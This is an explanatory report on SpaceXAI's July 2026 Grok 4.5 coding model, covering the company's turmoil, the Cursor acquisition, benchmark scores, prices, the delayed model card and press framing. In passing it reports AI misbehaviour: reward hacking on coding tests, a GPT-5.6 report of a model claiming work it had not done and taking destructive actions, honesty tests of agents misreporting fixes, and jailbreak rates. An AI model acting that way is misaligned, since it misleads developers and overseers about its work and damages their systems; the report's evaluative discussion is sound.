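# Press reception of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's July 2026 challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI

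## Why Musk's AI company was being written off before July 2026

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026. The company intended it mainly for programming and trained it partly on data from Cursor, an AI code editor whose maker, Anysphere, SpaceX had agreed to buy. Much of the press presented the model as Musk's answer to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose programming tools led the market. That description would have seemed odd a few months earlier, when Musk's company had reportedly lost all its other founders and was renting a data center to Anthropic.

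The company was called xAI until early July 2026. Musk was already writing "SpaceXAI" in posts in May, and some outlets kept using the old name after the change.

### Coding agents and the money in them

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works through a programming job over many steps instead of answering a single question. Suppose a developer wants a faulty login page fixed. The model writes a plan and a list of the files it needs. Because the model can only produce text, a second program, called the harness, opens those files and passes their contents to the model. The model then writes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and SpaceXAI's Grok Build are harnesses. The same model can do better in one harness than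 in another, which makes it harder to compare two companies' agents.

AI companies charge for this work by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Customers usually pay a higher rate for the tokens a model produces than for those it takes in. Because an agent repeatedly takes in files, error messages and a record of its own earlier steps, one repair can use far more tokens than a chat. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 3 June before selling shares to the public, accordingly lists "sustained inference demand" among the attractions of coding. Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.

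A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. In its prospectus, SpaceX based a claim about Grok's scientific reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a standard set of questions that experts wrote and checked. Coding benchmarks typically give a model a software task and run tests on the result. A good score is evidence of how the model performs on similar tasks in the same test setup, and a developer's own project may be quite different.

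By the spring of 2026, coding was a business in which AI companies had found "early commercial traction", according to Reuters' *SpaceX Holds Option to Buy AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's growth was the most striking. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, a MarketWatch story carried by Morningstar, reported that the company's run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion by early May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Demand was so heavy that Anthropic had to ration access with five-hour limits and caps at peak times. The $30 billion covers everything Anthropic sold, so it doesn't show whether coding had become the main source of income for AI companies generally, but it does explain why a competitor without a good coding tool would worry.

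### The founders leave

xAI was such a competitor. SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The social network X, which xAI had bought the year before, came with it.

Eight days later Tony Wu, the co-founder who led the reasoning team, announced his departure. Jimmy Ba, co-author of one of the most cited papers in the field, resigned within a day, reportedly amid tensions over demands to improve the models. On 11 February Musk told staff that xAI would now have four divisions, as Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. The new structure did not hold for long.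 Toby Pohlen, the co-founder whom Musk had put in charge of Macrohard, left within weeks, and the project reportedly went on pause. (SpaceX still listed it as under development in the June prospectus.)

On 12 March another co-founder, Guodong Zhang, announced that he was leaving. The same day Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had reportedly left by 28 March.

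Musk himself conceded at a conference in March that xAI was "currently behind on coding". The Information reported that the company was hiring two senior leaders from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who would report directly to him. The Next Web wrote that Musk had said the coding tools did not work and needed rebuilding, which is harsher than anything it quoted him saying. But the outlets agreed that xAI's tools were no match for Claude Code or Codex and that Musk was starting again.

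Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganization, saying that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. The Next Web concluded that the trouble was organizational and that no amount of capital could restore a research culture after its creators had left. It based this forecast on who had left rather than on anything the remaining staff had built. Musk expected the company to catch up with and overtake its competitors in coding by the middle of the year.

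Sceptics had firmer evidence in SpaceX's accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's AI segment, which includes X as well as Grok, took in $818 million and made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion. It spent a further $7.7 billion on capital equipment that quarter. Developers were also using xAI's models less. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, xAI's weekly volume had climbed to nearly 6 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2025, but the venture investor Tunguz found that it had fallen to 0.6 trillion by April. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from a model's maker, but a 90% fall in about half a year is hard to explain as noise.

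### A data center for Anthropic

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built in 2024 to train Grok. Fortune (2026) put the site at roughly 220,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, and reported that Grok had not used its full capacity. The article included an estimate that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. MarketWatch's figure for Anthropic was lower, but still at least thirty times the estimate for Grok.

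Musk was now renting infrastructure to Anthropic, a company he had called "evil" less than three months earlier. About a week after the announcement, Krietzberg asked in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, published by the news outlet Puck, whether xAI was abandoning the race to build the strongest models. He concluded that the move was more of a pivot than a surrender. Tejas Dessai, a research director at the fund company Global X, told him that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working for them", meaning infrastructure, and that the race to develop models might already be over.

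Krietzberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that downloads of the Grok app had fallen by more than half from a peak of 20 million. But the peak was in January, when Grok let users digitally undress people in photographs, so it is an inflated baseline. SpaceX reported that monthly users of Grok's AI features rose from 89 million at the end of December to 117 million at the end of March. Downloads can fall while use rises, because people can use Grok inside X without downloading anything. A better indicator for the business was a survey of 260,000 Americans, also cited by Krietzberg, in which 0.174% paid for Grok and 6% paid for ChatGPT.

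The article also put the lease at up to $4 million a year, which must be a mistake. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower rate in May and June. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than four times what the whole AI segment earned in 2025. After the first three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so the income was less secure than the end date suggests.

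Some early commentators took the lease to mean that Grok was finished, because they assumed xAI had sold all its computing power. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called this a misconception, since Anthropic was getting Colossus 1 and xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2. Musk had posted that training had already moved there. In June, Willison added an update saying that Anthropic had also booked part of Colossus 2 and that Google had bought capacity too. In its prospectus, SpaceX put Anthropic's share at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, but told investors in the same passage that it was training a model called Grok-5 at Colossus 2 and had enough capacity left for its own needs. The lease is good evidence that xAI had more computing power than its customers needed, but not that it had stopped making models.

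Willison also noticed that the night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI gave developers about two weeks' notice that it would shut down several older models, including its earlier coding model, grok-code-fast-1. The timing was poor because the company was about to try to win over professional programmers. One developer, who had just moved a project to another of those models, swore never to depend on xAI's products again.

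### The option on Cursor

By then xAI had looked outside for help with coding. On 21 April SpaceX posted on X that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or else to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) gave the same terms that night. The post pre-empted a New York Times report that treated the deal as a finished acquisition, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, spoke only of a partnership to "scale up Composer", the company's own coding model.

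SpaceX described two contracts with Cursor in the prospectus. Under the first, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity, and the companies would work together on improving models, including Grok. The second gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor. If SpaceX dropped the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe the $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Once SpaceX was a listed company, it would have to pay that sum in cash, but it could pay the $60 billion for Cursor entirely in its own shares. These terms favored a purchase well before June.

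SpaceX largely wanted Cursor's data. Cursor has records of what programmers ask for, how they revise the results and how they decide to structure their software, and SpaceX expected this material to improve Grok's training. Cursor would also put Grok in front of many working developers. Cursor had reason to stop relying on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sold competing products, and Tunguz argued that this reliance squeezed its margins. SpaceX was offering about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November. To Martin Peers of The Information, the deal mostly raised the question of what SpaceX had got for the $250 billion it paid for xAI.

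SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June and exercised its option to buy Cursor on 16 June, a date confirmed by Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Under that day's merger agreement, which ANI (2026) summarized from SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator, Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary and its shareholders would receive SpaceX stock, priced at the average over the seven trading days before closing. The companies still needed regulatory approval and expected to close the deal in the third quarter. Cursor was therefore still a partner, not part of SpaceX, when Grok 4.5 came out, although Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) called it SpaceXAI's "Cursor unit" on the day of the release.

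### Grok Build and the private test

xAI's own coding agent arrived in May, between the option and the purchase. Grok Build runs from the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer, and at first xAI offered it only as an early test version to subscribers paying $300 a month. Tech Edition's *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent amid growing competition* set the launch against a count by The Information: more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, some of them from the teams working on coding. A product at that price, labelled as unfinished, did little to change the general view of the company.

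On Sunday 28 June, Musk posted that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. IANS reproduced the post in *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The new model was built on V9, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about three times the size of the model then in use on X. xAI had added Cursor's data in a supplementary round of training. Musk wrote that early evaluations put Grok 4.5 "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", Anthropic's Claude Opus line of models. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

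Musk did not name the evaluations or the version of Opus, and the only testers he mentioned worked at companies he runs, so outsiders had nothing to check. But the timing was close to what he had promised in March, when few people had reason to believe him.

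## What SpaceXAI claimed and what it published

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), published on 8 July, gave the first figures that outsiders could check. Cursor published its own announcement the same day. SpaceXAI later added a model card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and intended uses. The two companies were promoting a product, but other organizations ran some of the tests they cited, and several of the results are unflattering.

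### Training on Cursor's records

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs. It didn't publish the exact number, the length of the run or the size of the model. SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family", which fits the 1.5 trillion parameters Musk had mentioned in June.

The model is a mixture of experts, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Such a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so it is faster and cheaper to run than a conventional model of the same size. SpaceXAI filtered its training text by removing duplicates, scoring quality and favoring certain subjects. The training data also included "trillions of tokens" from Cursor that record how people and coding agents work with software projects.

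These records contain things that finished code leaves out. Once a faulty login page is fixed, for example, the project holds only the corrected file and perhaps a one-line note. A record of the session can also contain the request, the files the agent opened, its first attempt, the test that failed and the developer's rewrite of the result. A model that learns to predict the next step in such a record practices choosing which file to open, reading error messages and recovering from mistakes. Working changes that the developer discarded are also useful, because they show what programmers dislike even when the tests pass.

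Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor published a comparison of Grok 4.5 with and without Cursor's data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data helped. Cursor described the work as joint training, while SpaceXAI mentioned "supplemental training" on anonymized Cursor data in a footnote to the model card. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public, licensed, private and user sources but does not name Cursor. SpaceXAI's August update of that summary named Cursor, but only in connection with the extra training that produced Grok 4.6. The company was already vague about user data in December 2025, when Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it a zero for disclosure of which of its products supplied such data.

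SpaceXAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. There were hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software jobs, and both ordinary programs and other AI models graded the attempts. Some attempts ran for hours while training continued on others.

A model learns little from tasks it can already do, so Cursor needed problems that even the strongest models failed. Its engineers specified a problem and how to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the software environment around it. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

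Cursor had also trained its previous model, Composer 2.5, in a simulated version of its own harness, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Such training fits a model to particular tools, so if the companies trained Grok 4.5 the same way, it would probably do better in a familiar harness than in an unfamiliar one.

### Speed and token use

SpaceXAI put the model's speed at 80 tokens per second, which it described as typical of "fast" models, usually smaller and weaker ones. More unusually, it claimed that Grok 4.5 also needs fewer tokens to finish a job. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test using difficult faults in real software projects, SpaceXAI reported an average of 15,954 output tokens per task, against 67,020 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, or 4.2 times as many. Against comparable leading models in general, the company claimed a smaller advantage, with Grok 4.5 using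 about half as many tokens and under half as many steps.

The larger ratio comes from a comparison that favors Grok 4.5. Opus 4.8 was running at "max", an effort setting at which a model reasons at great length before it answers. This could have raised the ratio a lot, but SpaceXAI gave no figure for Opus at a lower setting. Opus also solved more of the tasks, though accounting for this lowers the ratio only slightly, to 3.9. If the averages include failed attempts, Grok 4.5 used about 25,000 output tokens for each task it solved and Opus used about 97,000.

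### The benchmark scores

SpaceXAI's launch post had charts for four coding tests: SWE-Bench Pro, two versions of DeepSWE, and Terminal-Bench. DeepSWE has tasks similar to SWE-Bench Pro's, selected so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In Terminal-Bench, an agent does command-line jobs such as system administration. SpaceXAI later updated the post with scores for the older Opus 4.7 and a fifth test, SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours and millions of tokens.

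The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newer and stronger model, GPT-5.5 came from OpenAI, and GLM 5.2 came from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model card is the source for the SWE-Bench Multilingual row, which covers code repairs in several programming languages, and for the SWE-Marathon scores of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GLM 5.2 | Who ran it |
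|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 80.4 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 62.1 | Grok: SpaceXAI or Cursor. Rivals: their makers or public leaderboards |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 55.8 | 40.1 | – | Artificial Analysis, using each maker's own harness |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53 | 70 | 67 | 59 | – | 44 | Datacurve, using one harness for all |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 78.9 | – | Grok: SpaceXAI, in Grok Build. Rivals: their makers or public leaderboards |
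| SWE-Marathon | 29 | 24 | 12 | 26 | 16 | 13 | Grok: not stated. Rivals: their makers or public leaderboards |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0 | – | 77.8 | 84.4 | – | – | Cursor, for Grok and GPT-5.5 |

Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 on every test they shared except SWE-Marathon. On SWE-Bench Pro the gap was nearly 16 points. Test conditions may explain some of that gap, because SpaceXAI used controls against reward hacking (getting the tests to pass without properly doing the work) but took its rivals' scores from elsewhere, where the controls may have been looser. But Grok 4.5 also trailed Fable 5 by 17 points on DeepSWE 1.1, and Datacurve, which created that test, ran all the models under the same conditions.

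The two DeepSWE rows are the best evidence in the table, since outsiders produced them. With each model in its maker's harness, Grok 4.5 finished six points ahead of Opus 4.8. In the shared harness it finished six points behind. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 all scored about three or four points higher on version 1.1 than on 1.0, while Grok 4.5 lost nine. The test itself changed between versions, so the harness may not be the whole explanation, but this is the pattern one would expect from a model that relies heavily on familiar tools. (Grok 4.7 has since reached 71% on version 1.1, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.)

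The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* wrongly described the nine-point drop as the difference between the maker's own testing and neutral testing. Artificial Analysis, not the maker, ran version 1.0. The mistake was easy to make the day after the release because SpaceXAI's original chart mentioned only the makers' harnesses. The company later added the tester's name. It also removed, without giving a reason, a claim that Grok 4.5 ranked first on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work.

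Cursor left out results from its own benchmark, CursorBench, explaining in a footnote that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data and given Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size. Handy AI wrote that the model had memorized the answers, a stronger claim than Cursor made, and concluded that none of the launch's charts deserved the benefit of the doubt any longer. The German business magazine cloudmagazin (2026) was more forgiving and took the footnote as a sign that companies now document such accidents instead of hiding them. The accident does not directly explain the scores in the table, since those tests use other software, but it shows that the companies' checks on their training data had missed Cursor's own code.

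### Prices

Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Singh (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, compared these prices with those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap version of the model family OpenAI was about to release. The last column below shows the cost, at list prices, of a job with 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, a plausible mix for an agent that reads far more than it writes.

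| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $1.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $15.00 |

With Grok 4.5, the job costs $2.60, which is $2 for input plus a tenth of the $6 output price. That is about a third of the cost with Opus 4.8 and about a sixth of the cost with Fable 5, but Luna is cheaper. The input price for Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 version, comes from NeuronFeed. Sol's $30 output price is less well documented than the other figures, but an error of $10 in it would change Sol's total by only $1.

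The example assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. If Grok 4.5 needs fewer, its cost advantage is larger. Based on SpaceXAI's own SWE-Bench Pro averages, the output for one task would cost about 10 cents with Grok 4.5 and $1.68 with Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, excluding input. Artificial Analysis independently measured the full cost per task.

Some of Grok 4.5's other charges were less attractive. Handy AI pointed out that both prices doubled for requests above 200,000 tokens, so the same job sent as a single request would cost $5.20. An agent normally sends many smaller requests, but these can grow past that limit in a long session. Agents also send the same material repeatedly, and AI companies discount this "cached" input. SpaceXAI charged $0.50 per million cached tokens, a quarter of its normal rate, while competitors charged between 1% and 10% of theirs. At 10%, cached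 input would cost the same on Opus 4.8 as on Grok 4.5. Cursor also sold a faster version of Grok 4.5 at $4 and $18, which would bring the job to $5.80.

### Three comparisons with Opus

In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", without saying which version of Opus he meant. Handy AI reported an internal assessment that rated the model "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7 and much faster. But Axios reported, based on the charts, that Grok 4.5 beat the newer Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks.

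The comparison with Opus 4.7, if anything, understated Grok 4.5's performance. Grok 4.5 scored higher on all four coding tests for which SpaceXAI published both scores, though its lead ranged from less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro to 22 points on DeepSWE 1.0. The claim is true but selective when the comparison is with Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 won two of the four tests in the original post and lost two, and it won three and lost three in the longer table above. "Opus-class" is a fair description of these results, provided the reader knows that Opus was no longer Anthropic's best model.

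Axios reported that SpaceXAI claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest ones, which Musk expected to overtake soon. On 9 July Musk went further and wrote that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Mythos and Fable were both newer Anthropic models than Opus. Musk expected Anthropic to have Mythos 2 ready soon, and the headline of Zimmermann's article quoted him as admitting "I was clearly wrong".

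A company's owner has little reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead the day after a product launch, so this is stronger evidence than his praise of his own model. But it was not entirely against his interests, since Anthropic was renting computing power from SpaceX.

The comparison with OpenAI also quickly went out of date. SpaceXAI's charts used GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

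### The missing model card

Handy AI looked for a model card the day after the release and found none. It warned that companies in regulated industries might be unable to use Grok 4.5, because their reviewers need such a document. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, contrasted SpaceXAI, which had told customers nothing about how its agent might fail, with OpenAI, whose report on GPT-5.6 described the model claiming work it had not done and taking destructive actions. Park concluded that SpaceXAI was betting on price over transparency. The article needs some caution, because its byline belongs to a "Forkast mind", possibly an AI, and it falsely claims that no independent tests existed, but it agrees with Handy AI that there was no model card. The developer Osmani liked the model for fast, lower-stakes work and said he would trust it more widely if SpaceXAI published more about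 safety and governance.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the release. It may have gone online later than that, so the delay was at least six days. The critics were therefore right when they wrote that Grok 4.5 had no model card, but the claim was out of date once the card was published.

Musk's company had done this before. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), and claimed to have run internal tests but gave no details. It eventually published a card for that model. The Grok 4.20 card came about four weeks after developers got access. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* list developer access on 10 March 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April.

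A more serious precedent involved an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which followed up a finding by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, that the company had released the model in breach of a safety policy it had only just published. The report came out the same week California passed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

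By these standards, six days was an improvement. But Cursor offered Grok 4.5 to customers on every plan from the first day, with double the usual allowance for a week, so many of them could have used it on their code before any safety results were available.

### What the card contained

SpaceXAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to describe what the model could do, and about half of the 22 pages cover coding, office work and research. In most of the safety tests, the company gave Grok 4.5 requests it should refuse and counted how often it complied. It complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in six languages, 0.5% of those involving self-harm and none involving child sexual abuse. With all safeguards on, it refused 97.9% of dangerous questions about biology and 96.7% of those about chemistry.

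The figure for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was 0.73%. It is odd for a model to give in to jailbreaks less often than to direct requests. The two sets of prompts presumably differed, but SpaceXAI included neither in the card, so readers cannot judge how hard the tests were.

Other tests dealt with honesty. On an internal test of whether a coding agent truthfully reports what it has done, Grok 4.5 scored 84% and Opus 4.8 scored 59%. This matters because a developer may not notice for days that an agent never made the fix it described. SpaceXAI also reported unsupported claims in only 0.98% of answers to factual questions, although Artificial Analysis got a much worse result when it measured how often the model guesses instead of admitting ignorance. Grok 4.5, which Musk had promoted as "maximally truth-seeking", showed bias on contentious questions 20.4%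 of the time, by favoring one side or offering opinions where it should have stayed neutral. SpaceXAI called this "contained" and gave no rival's score.

Grok 4.5 answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. SpaceXAI judged the model's hazardous knowledge to be below the level of concern, but didn't say what that level was. The company's April card for Grok 4.20 linked its tests to a published risk framework and included a section on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Grok 4.5 card has no such section and doesn't mention the framework.

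In a brief statement of limits, SpaceXAI said it did not intend the model to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law, finance or safety-critical systems without human oversight and expert checks. Cursor was advertising it for finance and legal work. The two positions are compatible if a person reviews the output, but the announcement did not mention that condition.

### The revision of 20 July

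SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July, changing the description of one test but leaving the safety scores the same. In the first version, the company wrote that it had run the hazardous-knowledge questions with safeguards on. In the second, it wrote that it had run the tests in that section without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The difference is important for working out how much dangerous information the model would give to the public.

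The comparisons with rivals changed more. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent reproduces known security flaws, the first card gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Opus 4.8 zero because, as a footnote explained, Opus had refused to take part. In the revision, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with Anthropic's own figure of 78.1%, which cut Grok's apparent lead over Opus from 80 points to about two. It also added two models that beat Grok 4.5. Another correction helped Grok 4.5 by lowering Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, from 65.5% to 54.8%, compared with Grok's 51.2%.

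SpaceXAI also added results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 beat it by more than 11 points on APEX-SWE but was well behind it on a test of office work. The revision also appears to have introduced a new mistake. Grok 4.5's listed accuracy on DeepSearchQA, a test of research skills, fell from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the models' scores on an unrelated database test in the same card. None of these errors affects the main coding results, but they are a reason to check any number in the card against its original source.

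### The delay in the European Union

Grok 4.5 was unavailable in the EU at launch, in SpaceXAI's own products and through its API, which lets developers use the model in their own software. SpaceXAI promised access by mid-July. It opened the API console to EU users on 17 July, nine days after the release elsewhere and three days after the date it gave in its EU training summary.

cloudmagazin blamed the delay on the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, but acknowledged that SpaceXAI had not given a detailed reason. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. One of those duties is to publish the training summary, and European Commission's *General FAQ* advises companies to make it available alongside the model. SpaceXAI's summary bears the date 8 July, so if the date is right, that document was ready on launch day and something else held up the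 release.

European customers could learn little about the model from the summary. Maynard compared it with ten others in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that Grok 4.5 shared the top band for training-data size, more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with an open model of only three billion parameters. Grok 4.5's summary was the only one in the collection from a company that had not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

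## How news outlets framed the launch

Most news reports about Grok 4.5 appeared between 7 and 10 July 2026, before SpaceXAI had published a model card and when few outside tests were available. Nearly thirty of them, in English, French, Chinese, Turkish and Ukrainian, show which stories reporters chose to tell and how claims spread between outlets. This sample can't show how common each story was in the press as a whole.

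### The memo that named the rivals

News outlets were comparing the model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's a day before it launched. On Tuesday 7 July, The Information reported, citing a memo to staff, that SpaceXAI and Cursor planned to launch their first joint model as soon as Wednesday. Reuters relayed the story the same day. According to the report, the companies had postponed a launch planned for earlier in the week to make the model more efficient. The model would supposedly process information fast enough to be "competitive in some respects" with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor declined to comment, SpaceXAI did not immediately respond, and Reuters said it could not verify the report.

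This claim was modest, since it was mostly about speed, was qualified by "in some respects", and reached Reuters readers third-hand. The wording soon became stronger. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model*, published on Wednesday before the release, described the memo as "pitting" the new model against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which sounds like a contest of general ability. The Next Web also warned that the memo was "a claim, not a benchmark" and pointed out that it did not name the model, at a time when Cursor had its own model line, Composer.

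The memo's choice of rival models favored Grok 4.5. Anthropic already had the stronger Fable 5, and OpenAI had just won clearance to release GPT-5.6 more widely. A reporter who used the memo's comparison would therefore be judging Grok 4.5 against models that were no longer their makers' best, or soon wouldn't be. Axios did tell readers on launch day that Anthropic and OpenAI had better models, but didn't name them.

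The memo was only one source of this framing. Musk had compared the model with Opus in June, and he called it "Opus-class" in a post hours after the memo story. SpaceXAI also used the same two rivals in its charts. The memo mattered mainly for its timing, because it gave reporters the comparison, with version numbers, when only the companies and their invited testers had used the model.

### Catching up, challenging and retaliating

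The press was already describing a contest with Anthropic and OpenAI about three weeks before Grok 4.5 launched. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June, The Decoder (2026) presented the deal as help for a struggling xAI that needed to catch up with the two companies. Entrepreneur's *SpaceX’s First Big Move After Its Record IPO* (2026) more bluntly described Musk as "still losing the AI coding war" and called Cursor "Musk’s answer". In July, the press presented Grok 4.5 as that answer instead.

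In July, the Chinese outlet NetEase Tech (网易科技) gave one of the plainest versions of the catch-up framing. *SpaceX发力大模型竞争！* (2026) called the model the latest move by Musk's company to catch up with competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It based this on the late arrival of Grok Build and Musk's admission about coding, rather than on test scores. This was probably the easiest framing to defend on launch day, because a company can be behind even if its new model is good.

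Peers sounded mildly surprised in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, his column for The Information. He opened with "How about that?" and wrote that SpaceX's AI unit was releasing products of value to businesses. The company had struggled to meet that low standard in the spring.

Other outlets used more combative language. Le Monde Informatique's headline, *xAI lance Grok 4.5 pour défier OpenAI et Anthropic*, used the French verb for "challenge", though the article turned almost immediately to cost. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceXAI Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Enterprise-Focused Grok 4.5* presented the challenge as the model's move beyond software into legal, financial and cybersecurity work. The analyst firm Constellation Research called the launch SpaceXAI's "first volley in the model wars", although the company had already been releasing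 models for years as xAI.

The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber went furthest, describing the model as Musk's "retaliation" against OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline, *Elon Musk’tan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e misilleme*. The word implies an earlier attack, and it is an odd choice for Anthropic, which was a paying customer of SpaceX.

In its summary, DonanımHaber wrote without attribution that Grok 4.5 offered Opus 4.7-level performance with higher speed and lower cost. Musk had posted that, in the company's internal assessment, the model was roughly comparable to Opus 4.7. The published coding scores support the comparison, but readers of the summary couldn't have known that it came from the model's owner.

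### Price as the story

Several outlets focused on Grok 4.5's low price. This was sensible on launch day, because reporters could quickly confirm the price but not the performance. Token bills were also a growing worry for companies that used a lot of AI, as SiliconANGLE and The Next Web reported.

Wheatley (2026), in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported SpaceXAI's claim that the model does the same work as its peers at about half the cost, thanks to "twice greater token efficiency". He wrote that this would be a compelling advantage "if true", and noted that the model's benchmark results fell just short of its main competitors', which is in some tension with doing the work "just as well".

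The figure of half the cost confuses tokens with money, since using half as many tokens halves the cost only if the price per token is the same. Grok 4.5's output tokens cost $6 per million and Opus 4.8's cost $25, so using half the tokens would reduce the output bill to 12% of Opus's (0.5 × 6 ÷ 25). Wheatley's version therefore understated SpaceXAI's claim, at least against Opus. Checking whether the claim holds in practice would require measurements as well as prices.

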